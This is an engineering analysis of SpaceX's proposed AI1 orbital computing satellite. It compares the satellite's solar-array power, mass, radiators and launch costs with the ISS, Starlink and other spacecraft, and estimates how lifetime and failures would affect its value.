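The International Space Station has the most powerful solar arrays in orbit. They supplied about 160 kW before NASA began adding newer ones in 2021 to raise the total to as much as 215 kW, according to Exterra JSC's *Second Pair of Redwire Roll-Out Solar Arrays Launched to ISS*. AI1's 150 kW array would give one uncrewed satellite nearly as much power as the station had before the upgrade. Large communications satellites have far less power. NASA's *Rapid IV Catalog* (2024) lists two of the biggest commercial designs, Lockheed Martin's LM2100 and Maxar's 1300, as supplying up to 16 kW to their payloads at the end of life. AI1's computer would draw 7.5 times as much on average.

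The table compares AI1's design figures with those of spacecraft hardware that has flown. The first three rows each describe a single wing, and the rest describe whole satellites. Power is for new panels unless noted. A dash means no reliable figure is available or the measure doesn't apply.

| Hardware | Size | Panel area | Power | Power per area | Mass | Specific power, array alone | Specific power, whole satellite |
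|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, one original wing | 34 × 12 m | 210 m² (cells only) | 31 kW | 148 W/m² | 1,100 kg | 28 W/kg | — |
| Space Station, one roll-out wing | 19.4 × 6.1 m | 119 m² | 28 kW | 236 W/m² | 331 kg | 85 W/kg | — |
| Ovzon 3 communications satellite, one wing | 12.6 × 2.7 m | 34 m² | 5.3 kW | 158 W/m² | 42.7 kg | 124 W/kg | — |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 30 m span | 105 m² | 16–26 kW (estimate) | 150–250 W/m² (assumed) | 800 kg | — | 20–33 W/kg |
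| Starlink V3 | Four 19 m segments | — | 32–52 kW (estimate) | — | 1,900 kg | — | 17–27 W/kg |
| Starcloud-1 | — | — | 0.7 kW (GPU's peak draw) | — | 60 kg | — | 12 W/kg (GPU's draw only) |
| AI1 (design) | 70 m span | 600 m² (derived) | 150 kW (new or aged not stated) | 250 W/m² | 2,100 kg (derived) | — | 70 W/kg |

### The Space Station's arrays

Each of the station's eight original wings is close in size to an AI1 wing, which would measure about 30 by 10 m if the gap between AI1's wings is 10 m. The station's wings also use silicon cells, mounted on a flexible blanket that folds like an accordion. But each original station wing produced about 31 kW when new, and each AI1 wing has to produce 75 kW. SpaceX would need better cells and would have to pack them more closely than the station's, which cover only about half of each wing's outline. It would also have to save a lot of mass, because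 two of the station's wings would outweigh a whole AI1 built to SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton.

The old wings provide a rare long record of how silicon arrays age in orbit. Redwire, which makes the station's newer wings, published power measurements from four of the station's eight power channels, each of which has one original wing. Before the upgrade, each of the four channels produced 17 to 21 kW (LaPointe 2023, *On-Orbit Results of ISS ROSA (iROSA) and Double Asteroid Redirect Test (DART)*), down from 31 kW when new. Two of the wings were then about 20 years old and the other two about 16, so output had fallen by 2.4% to 3.2% a year. The true rate of aging is probably lower, because the measurements were taken during ordinary operation, when shadows and imperfect pointing also reduce output.

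At those rates AI1's array would still produce 128 to 133 kW after five years, a little more than the 123 kW implied by Fraunhofer ISE's forecast for the Source Energy modules. But the station flies at about 400 km and never passes over the poles. AI1 would encounter more radiation in a near-polar orbit at 600 km, so the lower figure is the safer estimate. Repeated heating and cooling is less of a concern, because the oldest station wings have been through more than 100,000 eclipses, while AI1 would go through about 7,000 in five years.

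Opening the wings caused more trouble. When astronauts deployed the first pair in December 2000, panels on one wing stuck together and then separated suddenly, which shook tension cables off their reels. In 2007, another wing tore as it reopened after a move to a different part of the station. Spacewalkers repaired both. The first fault is more relevant to AI1, which would open its wings only once.

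NASA has since installed six roll-out wings in front of the old ones. Each is rated at 28 kW when new, but the four channels that LaPointe lists gained only 7 to 9 kW apiece, mainly because the new wings shade parts of the old ones. NASA therefore has to model the old and new arrays together, as Korn (2024) describes in *iROSA Computational Model Development and Integration for the International Space Station*.

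Shading explains only part of the shortfall. The old and new wings together delivered 26 to 28 kW per channel, no more than the new wing's rating alone. LaPointe reports that every string of cells on the new wings performed as expected, so the rest of the shortfall probably comes from operating conditions or from limits in the station's older electrical equipment. AI1's power budget also starts from a rating, so its array could deliver less in practice.

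### How roll-out and folding arrays save mass

Power Systems Design (2017) describes a traditional satellite solar array as stiff panels joined by mechanical hinges. Each panel is usually a honeycomb core between two thin sheets, with the cells glued to the front. The panel holds its own shape, but much of its mass produces no power.

A roll-out array replaces the panels with a flexible sheet. In Redwire's design, a light mesh carries the cells, and a springy tube called a boom runs along each side, according to eoPortal's *ISS*. Before launch, technicians flatten the booms and roll them up with the mesh. The booms store energy like a coiled tape measure and push the wing open when released, so the wing needs no motor. The first four wings on the International Space Station took between 9.5 and 10.5 minutes to open.

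A flat-folding array also uses a flexible sheet, but folds it into a thin pack. A separate mast then pulls the sheet open and keeps it tight. The mast is an extra mechanism, but the folded array can be wide and flat, which suits satellites stacked for launch.

In the table, the station's roll-out wing produces three times as much power per kilogram as the original wing. Much of the gain comes from its more efficient multi-junction cells, and the rest comes from its lighter structure, even though the wing carries fittings that let astronauts install it by hand.

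Larger wings don't necessarily produce more power per kilogram. The masses and power ratings in Redwire's *ROSA* work out to 124 W/kg for a 5.3 kW wing, 85 W/kg for the 28 kW station wing and 71 W/kg for a 37 kW wing, the company's most powerful. The wings differ in more than size, so size alone may not explain the decline, but long wings do need thicker booms. Each AI1 wing would be twice as powerful as the 37 kW wing.

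The main sacrifice is stiffness, because a flexible sheet has almost none of its own and depends on its booms or mast. The 8.6 m roll-out wings on DART, the NASA spacecraft that hit an asteroid in 2022, had to complete each sway in four seconds or less. A 30 m wing with the same booms and the same mass per meter would take about 50 seconds. AI1's wings would also be about four times as wide as DART's, and the extra mass per meter would slow them further. SpaceX has to use much stiffer supports or accept very slow swaying.

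How much array stiffness matters depends on the satellite's job. Yates (2023) lists high stiffness first among the design requirements for the arrays on Maxar's WorldView Legion imaging satellites. Unlike AI1, those satellites have to turn toward a target and settle quickly.

Flexible arrays also protect their cells less. A honeycomb panel shields the backs of the cells from radiation and stops some small debris, while a thin sheet does much less of both. Adding a layer of glass a tenth of a millimeter thick as extra shielding would add about 0.25 kg per square meter, or 150 kg over AI1's whole array.

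SpaceX's 250 W/m² is more likely to apply to AI1's cell-covered panels than to its whole wings. None of the flown wings with a published rating produces that much over its full area, although the two roll-out wings in the table use more efficient cells than AI1 probably would. Such cells produce roughly 350 W/m² when tightly packed, so the station's roll-out wing would need only 80 m² of them to produce its 28 kW. It measures 119 m² because booms, edges and gaps take up about a third of it. If AI1's wings had the same share of empty space, they would have to cover about 900 m² instead of 600 m², but SpaceX can probably pack its cells more closely on much wider wings.

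Flight measurements suggest that engineers can predict a new array's output well. One section of DART's array delivered about 430 W per wing a few weeks after launch, slightly more than the predicted 411 to 415 W. Aging is harder to test in advance. LaPointe rates the wings of Ovzon 3, a communications satellite that reached orbit in January 2024, at 5.3 kW when new, and also gives a figure of 3.8 kW without stating the wings' age. If the second is an end-of-life figure, the designers allowed for a 28% loss.

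### Starlink's power

SpaceX prefers to compare AI1 with Starlink, but the power of Starlink satellites has to be estimated from their size. The V2 Mini, which SpaceX has launched since 2023, has two arrays, each 12.8 m long, and a mass of 800 kg, according to a filing cited by SpaceNews. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX unveils first batch of larger upgraded Starlink satellites* gives a body width of 4.1 m and a total surface area of 116 m². If the arrays are as wide as the body, they cover 105 m², leaving a plausible 11 m² for the body.

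At 150 to 250 W/m², those arrays would produce 16 to 26 kW. A V2 Mini's thruster alone draws 4.2 kW and has to fire for long periods as the satellite climbs, so the 1 to 3 kW that a reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article gave for Starlink satellites is too low for that model.

Starlink V3 generates about twice as much power as V2, from four 19 m blanket segments stitched together, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026). That implies 32 to 52 kW. The Mobile Internet Resource Center (2025) gives V3's mass as about 1,900 kg.

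On these estimates, AI1's array would be six to nine times as powerful as a V2 Mini's and three to five times as powerful as a V3's. Ian Dahl said AI1's radiators would be about the size of V3's solar arrays. If V3's panels also produce 250 W/m², the ratios would be higher, with AI1's array about 11 times as powerful as a V2 Mini's and 5.5 times as powerful as a V3's.

The difference in average power is even larger, because Starlink satellites can spend more than a third of an orbit in shadow, while AI1 would be in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX also turns Starlink's arrays partly away from the Sun to make the satellites look fainter from the ground, which significantly reduces their power, according to the company's *Starlink Constellation and Hardware Development*. AI1's wiring and converters would have to carry their full load for months without a break, which Starlink's equipment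 rarely does.

V3's flight record is short. Its first satellites flew on a brief test in July 2026, with instructions to extend their arrays and try out their lasers, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX Deploys First Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship Flight 13* (2026). Wall's *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026) reports that the first to reach orbit launched on September 28. All 26 still had to pass checks before entering service, according to CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*. Starlink was operating V3 satellites by November 23, according to ADSLZone's *Starlink ya ha dado el salto a sus satélites V3 más avanzados* (2026). Two months in orbit is long enough to reveal a faulty hinge or connector, but too short to show how the arrays age.

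### Starcloud's single GPU

Starlink can't show how data center chips behave in orbit. The best evidence comes from Starcloud, a startup that launched a 60 kg satellite with one Nvidia H100 GPU in November 2025. Starcloud says the satellite was the first to train a language model in space, using a very small model called nanoGPT. ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* quotes Philip Johnston, the company's chief executive, as saying that the satellite also returned an enormous amount of data on how the chip operates there. The SatNOGS satellite database entry *STARCLOUD-1* lists it as operational.

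An H100 draws up to 700 W, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1* (Wondrasek, 2026). AI1's computer would draw about 170 times as much on average, and its 72 GPUs would have to work together as one machine. Starcloud-1 is therefore good evidence that a commercial GPU can survive launch and do useful work in orbit, but it has little bearing on whether a full rack can. Wondrasek also reports that an earlier mission with a different Nvidia GPU, the A6000, failed during or soon after launch, so even survival isn't assured.

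Wondrasek also cites an estimate by the consultancy ABI Research that one H100 needs about 1.1 m² of radiator. At the same ratio, a 120 kW computer would need about 190 m², a little less than the 220 m² that AI1's radiators provide if both faces radiate.

### Whether Starlink experience carries over

SpaceX says its AI satellites use "proven technology" and are more streamlined than the Starlink satellites it already mass-produces. The company had about 9,600 operating satellites at the end of March, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale. In September, Musk put the number at 11,000, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Starlink V3 deployment begins* (2026).

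The claim is strongest for thrusters and lasers. Thousands of V2 Minis have flown with the argon thruster. It has a mass of 2.1 kg, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Unveils Starlink ‘V2 Mini’ Satellites with ‘Step Forward’ Improvements* (2023), so AI1 could carry several with almost no effect on its total mass. Most Starlink satellites carry three laser terminals, so SpaceX has operated more than 20,000 terminals. V3 has six faster ones, rated at 400 gigabits per second each, and three of those would be enough for the roughly one terabit per second Musk mentioned for AI1.

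That requirement may have grown. In October, SatNews' headline *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) gave a power figure that matches the peak Musk gave for AI1 in July. If the headline refers to AI1 and all 10 Tbps travels by laser, the satellite would need 25 of V3's laser links or a much faster link design.

AI1's solar arrays are only partly comparable to Starlink's. In the June video, SpaceX presented Starlink's arrays as the expertise it most wanted to reuse, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk Reveals New Insane Project* (2026). SpaceX has plenty of practice making them, since every thousand V2 Minis carry as much panel area as 175 AI1 satellites. But each AI1 wing would have nearly six times the area of a V2 Mini wing, and SpaceX plans to fill it with cells from a new factory. The company's experience manufacturing and deploying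 flexible arrays should transfer well, but its record on stiffness, high-voltage wiring and cell aging will be less applicable.

SpaceX and its critics disagree most about cooling. The critics object to the scale, because each Starlink satellite handles only a small fraction of AI1's heat. Duprey, in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First 'AI Satellite'*, calls AI1 an entirely different category of spacecraft and thinks cooling may decide whether it succeeds. According to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*, Musk replied to such doubts in March that SpaceX "knows how to do heat rejection", citing the 10,000 satellites it had in orbit. He also pointed out that the radiator is much smaller than the solar arrays.

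Musk's reply doesn't answer the objection, because operating 10,000 satellites that each shed a modest amount of heat doesn't test a system that sheds a large amount from one place. The two faces of a V2 Mini's 11 m² body could together radiate about 9 kW at 27 °C, before counting the heat they absorb, so a satellite of that kind can rely largely on its own surface. AI1 has to collect 13 times as much heat from a computer about the size of a cabinet and pump it through liquid loops into panels that unfold in orbit. SpaceX has not described a system like that on any Starlink satellite. Its Dragon capsules do use pumped coolant and body-mounted radiators to cool their crews and equipment, but they handle far less heat and fly for months instead of years.

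The radiator's size relative to the arrays is relevant to mass and area but is little guide to reliability, because even a small radiator running at high temperature needs pumps, seals and flexible joints that last five years.

SpaceX's better argument is that it can learn quickly from failures. When the first V2 Minis had problems in early 2023, Musk said the company would bring some of them down and test the others before raising them to higher orbits. SpaceX then launched thousands more. It has also cut the V2 Mini's mass from 800 kg to about 575 kg, the Mobile Internet Resource Center's figure for the current version. AI1 could follow the same course, with high losses at first and steady improvement later. But each loss would cost more, because every AI1 carries a full rack of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

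## What 70 kW per ton means for each kilogram launched

SpaceX has not published AI1's mass, but the "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kW per ton that SpaceX gives on its Starmind page implies one. For a ton of 1,000 kg, the figure equals 70 W/kg, or 14.3 kg of satellite per kilowatt. The total mass depends on which power SpaceX used:

150 kW (peak) ÷ 70 kW per ton ≈ 2.14 tons

120 kW (average) ÷ 70 kW per ton ≈ 1.71 tons

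The heavier result is more likely, because 150 kW is also the array's rating and a company choosing between two power figures would normally pick the one that makes its satellite look better. In that case, AI1 would supply its computer with an average of only 56 W/kg, or 1 kW for every 17.9 kg.

SpaceX wrote "tonne", the usual spelling for the metric unit, in the passage of its FCC application that ORAC quotes. If it meant US short tons (907 kg) instead, the specific power would be 77 W/kg, and the two possible masses would be about 1.94 and 1.56 metric tons.

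SpaceX's May letter to the FCC points to a heavier satellite of 3,000 kg. At that mass, a 150 kW array would give 50 W/kg, and the 175 kW array that the letter's dimensions suggest would give 58 W/kg. SpaceX may have rounded the mass up for its debris analysis, or it may have expected to cut the mass by almost a ton.

### Whether everything fits into 2.1 tons

The computer's mass is the easiest to estimate because Nvidia puts its space rack at about half a ton. The ground rack is about three times as heavy and would make up about 70% of the mass of a 2.14-ton satellite.

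*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a mass of 2 to 10 kg/m² for radiators, including the supporting structure and protection against punctures. At that rate, AI1's 110 m² of panel would weigh 220 to 1,100 kg, plus a few tens of kilograms of coolant. The Space Station's main radiators are heavier, at about 14 kg/m². If AI1's weighed as much per square meter, they would total 1.5 tons, and together with the computer they would take up nearly all of the 2.14 tons.

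Turyshev also gives mass ranges for the other equipment on a satellite with a 100 kW computer, which the table uses without scaling them up for AI1. The table leaves out his allowance for packaging the computer, which Nvidia's half ton should mostly cover, and his 10–25% margin for growth. The light battery is for a computer that slows down during eclipses, and the heavy one is for a computer that keeps running at 120 kW.

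| Part | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Radiators and coolant | 250 kg | 1,150 kg |
| Battery | 90 kg | 690 kg |
| Structure, deployment and pointing | 230 kg | 820 kg |
| Propulsion and propellant | 80 kg | 500 kg |
| Electronics, wiring, communications and shielding | 45 kg | 560 kg |
| Total without the solar array | 1,195 kg | 4,220 kg |

The heavy total is almost twice AI1's implied mass before adding a solar array, so SpaceX has to stay close to the light column.

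That looks realistic for propulsion. SpaceX's argon thrusters expel gas at about 25 km/s, so they need little of it. A 2.14-ton satellite would need about 17 kg of propellant to climb from 350 to 600 km and later slow by 50 m/s for disposal. Countering drag and avoiding collisions would take more, but the total, including tanks and thrusters, would probably stay within 80 kg.

The wiring is light only at high voltage. Suppose aluminum cables carry 75 kW from the middle of each wing to the computer, 20 m away, and lose 1% of the power. The conductors for both wings would weigh about 180 kg at 100 volts but about 3 kg at 800 volts, not counting insulation and connectors.

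Whatever mass remains is available for the 600 m² array. The next table uses the light total for everything else:

| Mass of the satellite | Left for the array | Array mass per area | Specific power the array needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 tons | 520 kg | 0.9 kg/m² | 290 W/kg |
| 2.14 tons | 950 kg | 1.6 kg/m² | 160 W/kg |
| 3.0 tons | 1,810 kg | 3.0 kg/m² | 83 W/kg |

The Space Station's roll-out wings produce 85 W/kg and Ovzon 3's produce 124 W/kg, so a 3-ton AI1 could use arrays no better than those already in orbit. A 2.14-ton AI1 would need an array near the top of the 30–165 W/kg range that Turyshev takes from a survey of spacecraft. If its radiators weighed 5 kg/m², Turyshev's base-case value, instead of 2 kg/m², the array would need to produce about 240 W/kg, well above that range.

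The radiators need the largest mass reduction relative to the Space Station's hardware. In the light column, they weigh about 1.3 tons less than they would at the station's mass per square meter. An array with the same mass per kilowatt as the station's roll-out wings would weigh about 1,760 kg, roughly twice the mass available for it in a 2.14-ton satellite, so the array has to be about 0.8 tons lighter.

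SpaceX seems to be aiming for an array light enough to fit. Its job advertisement for a solar cell engineer gives a target of more than 250 W/kg. A bare silicon wafer 150 micrometers thick weighs 0.35 kg/m² and would produce about 700 W/kg at AI1's power per area, so the target probably includes at least the protective cover and backing. If the target applies to the complete wing, AI1's array would weigh 600 kg, or 1 kg/m², at 250 W/kg.

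That mass is possible in theory. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates 0.52 kg/m² for very thin cells with their cover, backing and wiring. At 1 kg/m², that would leave SpaceX nearly 300 kg for the masts, hinges and frames that hold the array open. Those parts also have to be stiff, and the earlier estimates of how slowly the wings would sway suggest that stiffening them could add mass.

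Current Starlink satellites provide a rough check. A V2 Mini weighs 575 kg and has about 105 m² of solar panel, or 5.5 kg of satellite per square meter. AI1 would have 3.6 kg per square meter, including a half-ton computer and its radiators. If a third of the V2 Mini's mass is solar array, its panels weigh about 1.8 kg/m². AI1's array built the same way would weigh 1.1 tons, which is only somewhat too heavy for a 2.14-ton satellite.

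Gaalema and colleagues give a lower estimate for SpaceX's existing arrays, 50 W/kg for Starlink V3. At that figure, AI1's array alone would weigh 3 tons. The figure looks too low, at least for the V2 Mini. Google researchers put that satellite's power at about 28 kW, so at 50 W/kg its array would account for 560 of its 575 kg.

### What independent studies assume

Estimates of specific power for orbital computing differ by a factor of more than 30, partly because researchers count different kinds of power. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Suncatcher project, uses the V2 Mini as a stand-in for a future computing satellite. The paper's 28 kW figure is the solar array's output when new, before subtracting housekeeping power and conversion losses.

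| Satellite | Power counted | Specific power, whole satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, V2 Mini | New solar array | 49 W/kg |
| Turyshev, 1 MW base case | Computer, at the end of life | 17–29 W/kg |
| Gaalema and colleagues, integrated panels | Computer | 112.5 W/kg |
| AI1 at 2.14 tons | New solar array, or computer at its peak | 70 W/kg |
| AI1 at 2.14 tons | Computer, on average | 56 W/kg |

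AI1 would produce about 1.4 times as much solar power per kilogram as Google's estimate for the V2 Mini. That is a moderate improvement for a new design without a Starlink satellite's large antennas, though the mass saved by omitting them would have to offset the mass of AI1's computer and radiators.

Turyshev estimates a much higher mass, 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. At that rate, a satellite with a 120 kW computer would weigh 4 to 7 tons. In that estimate, the solar array and radiators alone account for 29.4 kg per kilowatt, more than AI1's total of 17.9 kg per average kilowatt.

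Three of his assumptions account for most of the gap. He uses an array of 100 W/kg, has the satellite generate 25% more power than the computer draws, and multiplies the radiating area by 5 kg/m². If SpaceX can build a 250 W/kg array, keep the extra power to 10% and radiate from both faces of each panel, the array and radiators fall to about 11.5 kg per kilowatt. His lowest figure for the remaining equipment of a 100 kW satellite is 7 kg per kilowatt, which brings the total to 18.5, very close to AI1's figure. SpaceX's claim is therefore consistent with his equations, but it requires an array that produces more power per kilogram than any in his range, and other equipment as light as his lowest figure.

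The design from Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin exceeds SpaceX's figure by replacing separate wings, radiators and a central computer with about 16,600 flat panels. Each panel would have solar cells on the front, chips inside and a radiator on the back, and would supply 1 kW to its chips. The radiator would double as the frame for the cells, and sealed chambers of water vapor would spread the heat without pumps. The satellite would weigh about 149 tons and unroll to a length of 2.2 km.

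Most of its advantage comes from the solar cells. The satellite would weigh about 3.1 kg per square meter of panel, slightly less than AI1's 3.6, but each square meter would supply 345 W to the chips. Reaching that output requires cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Nearly every component would have to be custom-made. The mass budget includes no battery because the design assumes an orbit at 1,000 km without eclipses. At that altitude, even a dawn–dusk orbit has eclipses of up to about 13 minutes.

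Small satellites provide far fewer watts per kilogram. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026) describes a 5 kW computing satellite for Mars orbit that would weigh 0.8 to 1.6 tons, or 3 to 6 W/kg. Sunlight is weaker at Mars, but the bigger problem is the weight of equipment that every satellite needs. Communications, propulsion, pointing, structure and control electronics would weigh 250 to 450 kg, or 50 to 90 kg per kilowatt. In the light estimate for AI1, similar equipment comes to about 3 kg per kilowatt because it supports a 120 kW computer. This is a good reason for SpaceX to put a whole rack on each satellite.

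### From 100 kW per ton to 70

SpaceX's early plans assumed a lighter satellite. In its January application to the FCC, which ORAC quotes, the company wrote that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, each generating 100 kW of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts (GW) annually. Musk called this "the basic math" in his February statement on buying xAI, which appears in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*. The 100 kW per tonne figure illustrated scale, and neither text describes a satellite design that reaches it. ISS Tracker also lists 100 kW for the AI Sat Mini that Musk showed in March, but that is power per satellite, not per ton.

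At 70 kW per ton, a million tons of satellites would add 70 GW at peak, or 56 GW on average. Adding 100 GW of average computing a year would take 1.79 million tons, or about 833,000 satellites.

Musk's planned launch rate would almost cover the difference. In the same statement, he described hourly launches carrying 200 tons each, or 1.75 million tons a year. With AI1 satellites, that is enough for 98 GW of average computing. But two years at that rate would exceed the FCC's limit of one million satellites, so SpaceX would need a new license or more powerful satellites.

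Gaalema and colleagues give SpaceX's goal as 100 to 150 kW per ton, so the company may regard 70 kW per ton as a starting point. To reach 100 with the June power figures, AI1 would have to weigh 1.5 tons. If everything except the array had the mass given in the light estimate, about 300 kg would remain for the array, which would need to produce roughly 490 W/kg. SpaceX would more likely have to lighten the computer and radiators too, or build a larger satellite so that the fixed equipment makes up a smaller share of the mass.

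SpaceX's advertised 70 kW per ton is based on peak power, so it would not reflect a drop in the average computing power per kilogram. At that ratio, the July design, with a peak of 250 kW, would weigh about 3.6 tons. Its average of 160 kW would then be only 45 W/kg, a fifth less than the June design's 56 W/kg.

### How many launches a gigawatt takes

A Starship carrying 100 tons could lift 46 satellites of 2.14 tons each, with a combined average computing power of 5.5 megawatts. One gigawatt of average computing power would take about 8,300 satellites and 180 launches, or one launch every two days for a year.

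The satellites also have to fit inside Starship. Gaalema and colleagues assume an extended version with a cargo space 8 m in diameter and 22 m long, which would give each of the 46 satellites about 24 m³. By their figures, the station's roll-out wings store 40 kW of array per cubic meter when folded, and Starlink V3's arrays store an estimated 15 kW. At those densities, AI1's array would take up 4 to 10 m³. Radiator panels 3 cm thick would add a little over 3 m³, and the computer about half a cubic meter. The satellites should fit if their folded parts stack well, but a shorter cargo space or awkwardly shaped parts could reduce the number each launch carries.

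Starship has not yet carried a 100-ton load. On September 28 it took its first 26 Starlink V3 satellites to orbit, about 49 tons at 1,900 kg each, though it may have been able to lift more. The same load of AI1 satellites would be 23 per launch, so a gigawatt would take about 360 launches. At 100 tons per launch, the heavier July design would need about 220 launches for a gigawatt, even though it would take only 6,250 satellites.

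### What the launches would cost

Starship has only just begun taking satellites to orbit, so the next table uses prices from SpaceX's older rockets and a forecast. All three prices are from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. The costs cover only the launch of a 2.14-ton satellite.

| Price per kilogram | Basis | Per satellite | Per kilowatt of average computing | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
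| $3,600 | Falcon 9 | $7.7 million | $64,000 | $64 billion |
| $1,800 | Falcon Heavy | $3.9 million | $32,000 | $32 billion |
| $200 | Forecast for about 2035 | $430,000 | $3,600 | $3.6 billion |

The forecast extends a trend in which SpaceX's price fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. To reach $200, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons, or about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each. Starmind could account for much of that mass, since the 100,000 satellites that the FCC requires by 2035 would weigh 214,000 tons at AI1's implied mass. The argument is somewhat circular, because SpaceX would have to launch a very large number of satellites at higher prices before launches became cheap.

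But SpaceX pays its own costs, not the price it charges customers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launching on Starship could cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram if it uses each part ten times, and $15 or less if it uses each part a hundred times. At $60 per kilogram, putting an AI1 in orbit would cost about $130,000.

The satellite's mass would then matter less than the cost of building it. Halving the mass would save about $64,000 per launch, while the solar panels alone could cost up to $750,000 at Source Energy's price. If SpaceX had enough rockets, it might do better to use cheaper, heavier parts than to pay for the lightest ones.

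Turyshev puts the cost of a ground data center's buildings, cooling and electrical equipment at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the computers. For AI1's average of 120 kW, that is $1.2 million to $4.8 million. To match a ground data center, the launch and everything on the satellite except the computer would have to cost no more than that. A launch at Falcon 9's price would cost more than even the higher figure. At $200 per kilogram, the launch and $750,000 of solar panels would use up nearly all of the $1.2 million but only a quarter of the $4.8 million.

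Satellites also avoid electricity bills. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt, or $340,000 to $1.8 million for 120 kW over five years. At $200 per kilogram, AI1's launch would cost about $710 a year per average kilowatt, near the bottom of that range. The case for orbit is therefore much stronger if AI1 replaces a data center with expensive electricity.

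### Why lifetime matters as much as mass

Specific power shows how much computing capacity a launch adds, but the satellite's value also depends on how long that capacity lasts. If AI1 ran at 120 kW for its planned five years, it would deliver 600 kilowatt-years, or 0.28 kilowatt-years per kilogram launched. A satellite twice as heavy, running at the same power, would deliver as much per kilogram if it lasted ten years.

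Aging affects the advertised 70 kW per ton more than it affects the computer. If the array fell to 123 kW after five years, a 2.14-ton satellite would have 57 kW per ton. But AI1's array starts with more power than the computer uses on average, so in full sunlight the computer would lose less than 4% of its five-year total, even with the high housekeeping estimate. To guarantee 150 kW after five years, SpaceX would have to start with about 183 kW, which would add about 130 kg of array at 250 W/kg.

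Failures could reduce computing much more. Turyshev calculates that if satellites fail at a constant rate of 10% a year, then over five years a group of them delivers about 79% of the computing it would deliver without failures. At 20% a year, it delivers 63%. For AI1, these losses would be equivalent to cutting its average of 56 W/kg to 44 and 35 W/kg, respectively. Turyshev chose the rates as examples, and SpaceX's satellites could fail much less often. At 2% a year, the loss would be about 5%.

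The chips also lose value as newer ones do more work with the same power. A data center on the ground can replace its chips and keep its buildings, cooling and power supply, while SpaceX would have to replace the whole satellite. When Turyshev adds a 20% yearly loss of competitiveness to the 10% failure rate, the satellites deliver about 52% of the value they would deliver without either. That reduces the value per kilogram as much as nearly doubling the satellite's mass would.

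A longer life can justify some extra mass, such as radiation shielding. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Google's AI chips in a proton beam, the memory began to show irregularities after a dose of 2,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. They expect about 150 rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminum in a sun-synchronous orbit, so the memory would take more than 13 years to reach that dose. Turyshev gives about 5,000 rad over five years behind a few millimeters of aluminum at 600 km. At that rate, the memory would reach 2,000 rad in about two years.

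The two estimates use different models, and Nvidia's chips may respond differently from Google's. Still, thickening the aluminum around a half-cubic-meter computer from 3.5 to 10 mm would add only about 65 kg, or 3% of AI1's mass. If that prevented early failures, it would easily be worth the lower specific power.

Running the satellites for seven years instead of five would increase their total computing by more than a third, even with the array declining to 76% of its original output. SpaceX would have to raise AI1's average from 56 to about 76 W/kg to get the same gain from a lighter design. However, each of the two extra years would be worth less than one of the first five because the chips would be out of date.

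Lifetime also determines how many launches SpaceX needs to maintain the full constellation. Ars Technica puts the capacity of a million satellites at 120 GW. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to maintain that capacity, which would take about 4,300 launches of 100 tons, or 12 a day. A ten-year life would halve the launch rate.
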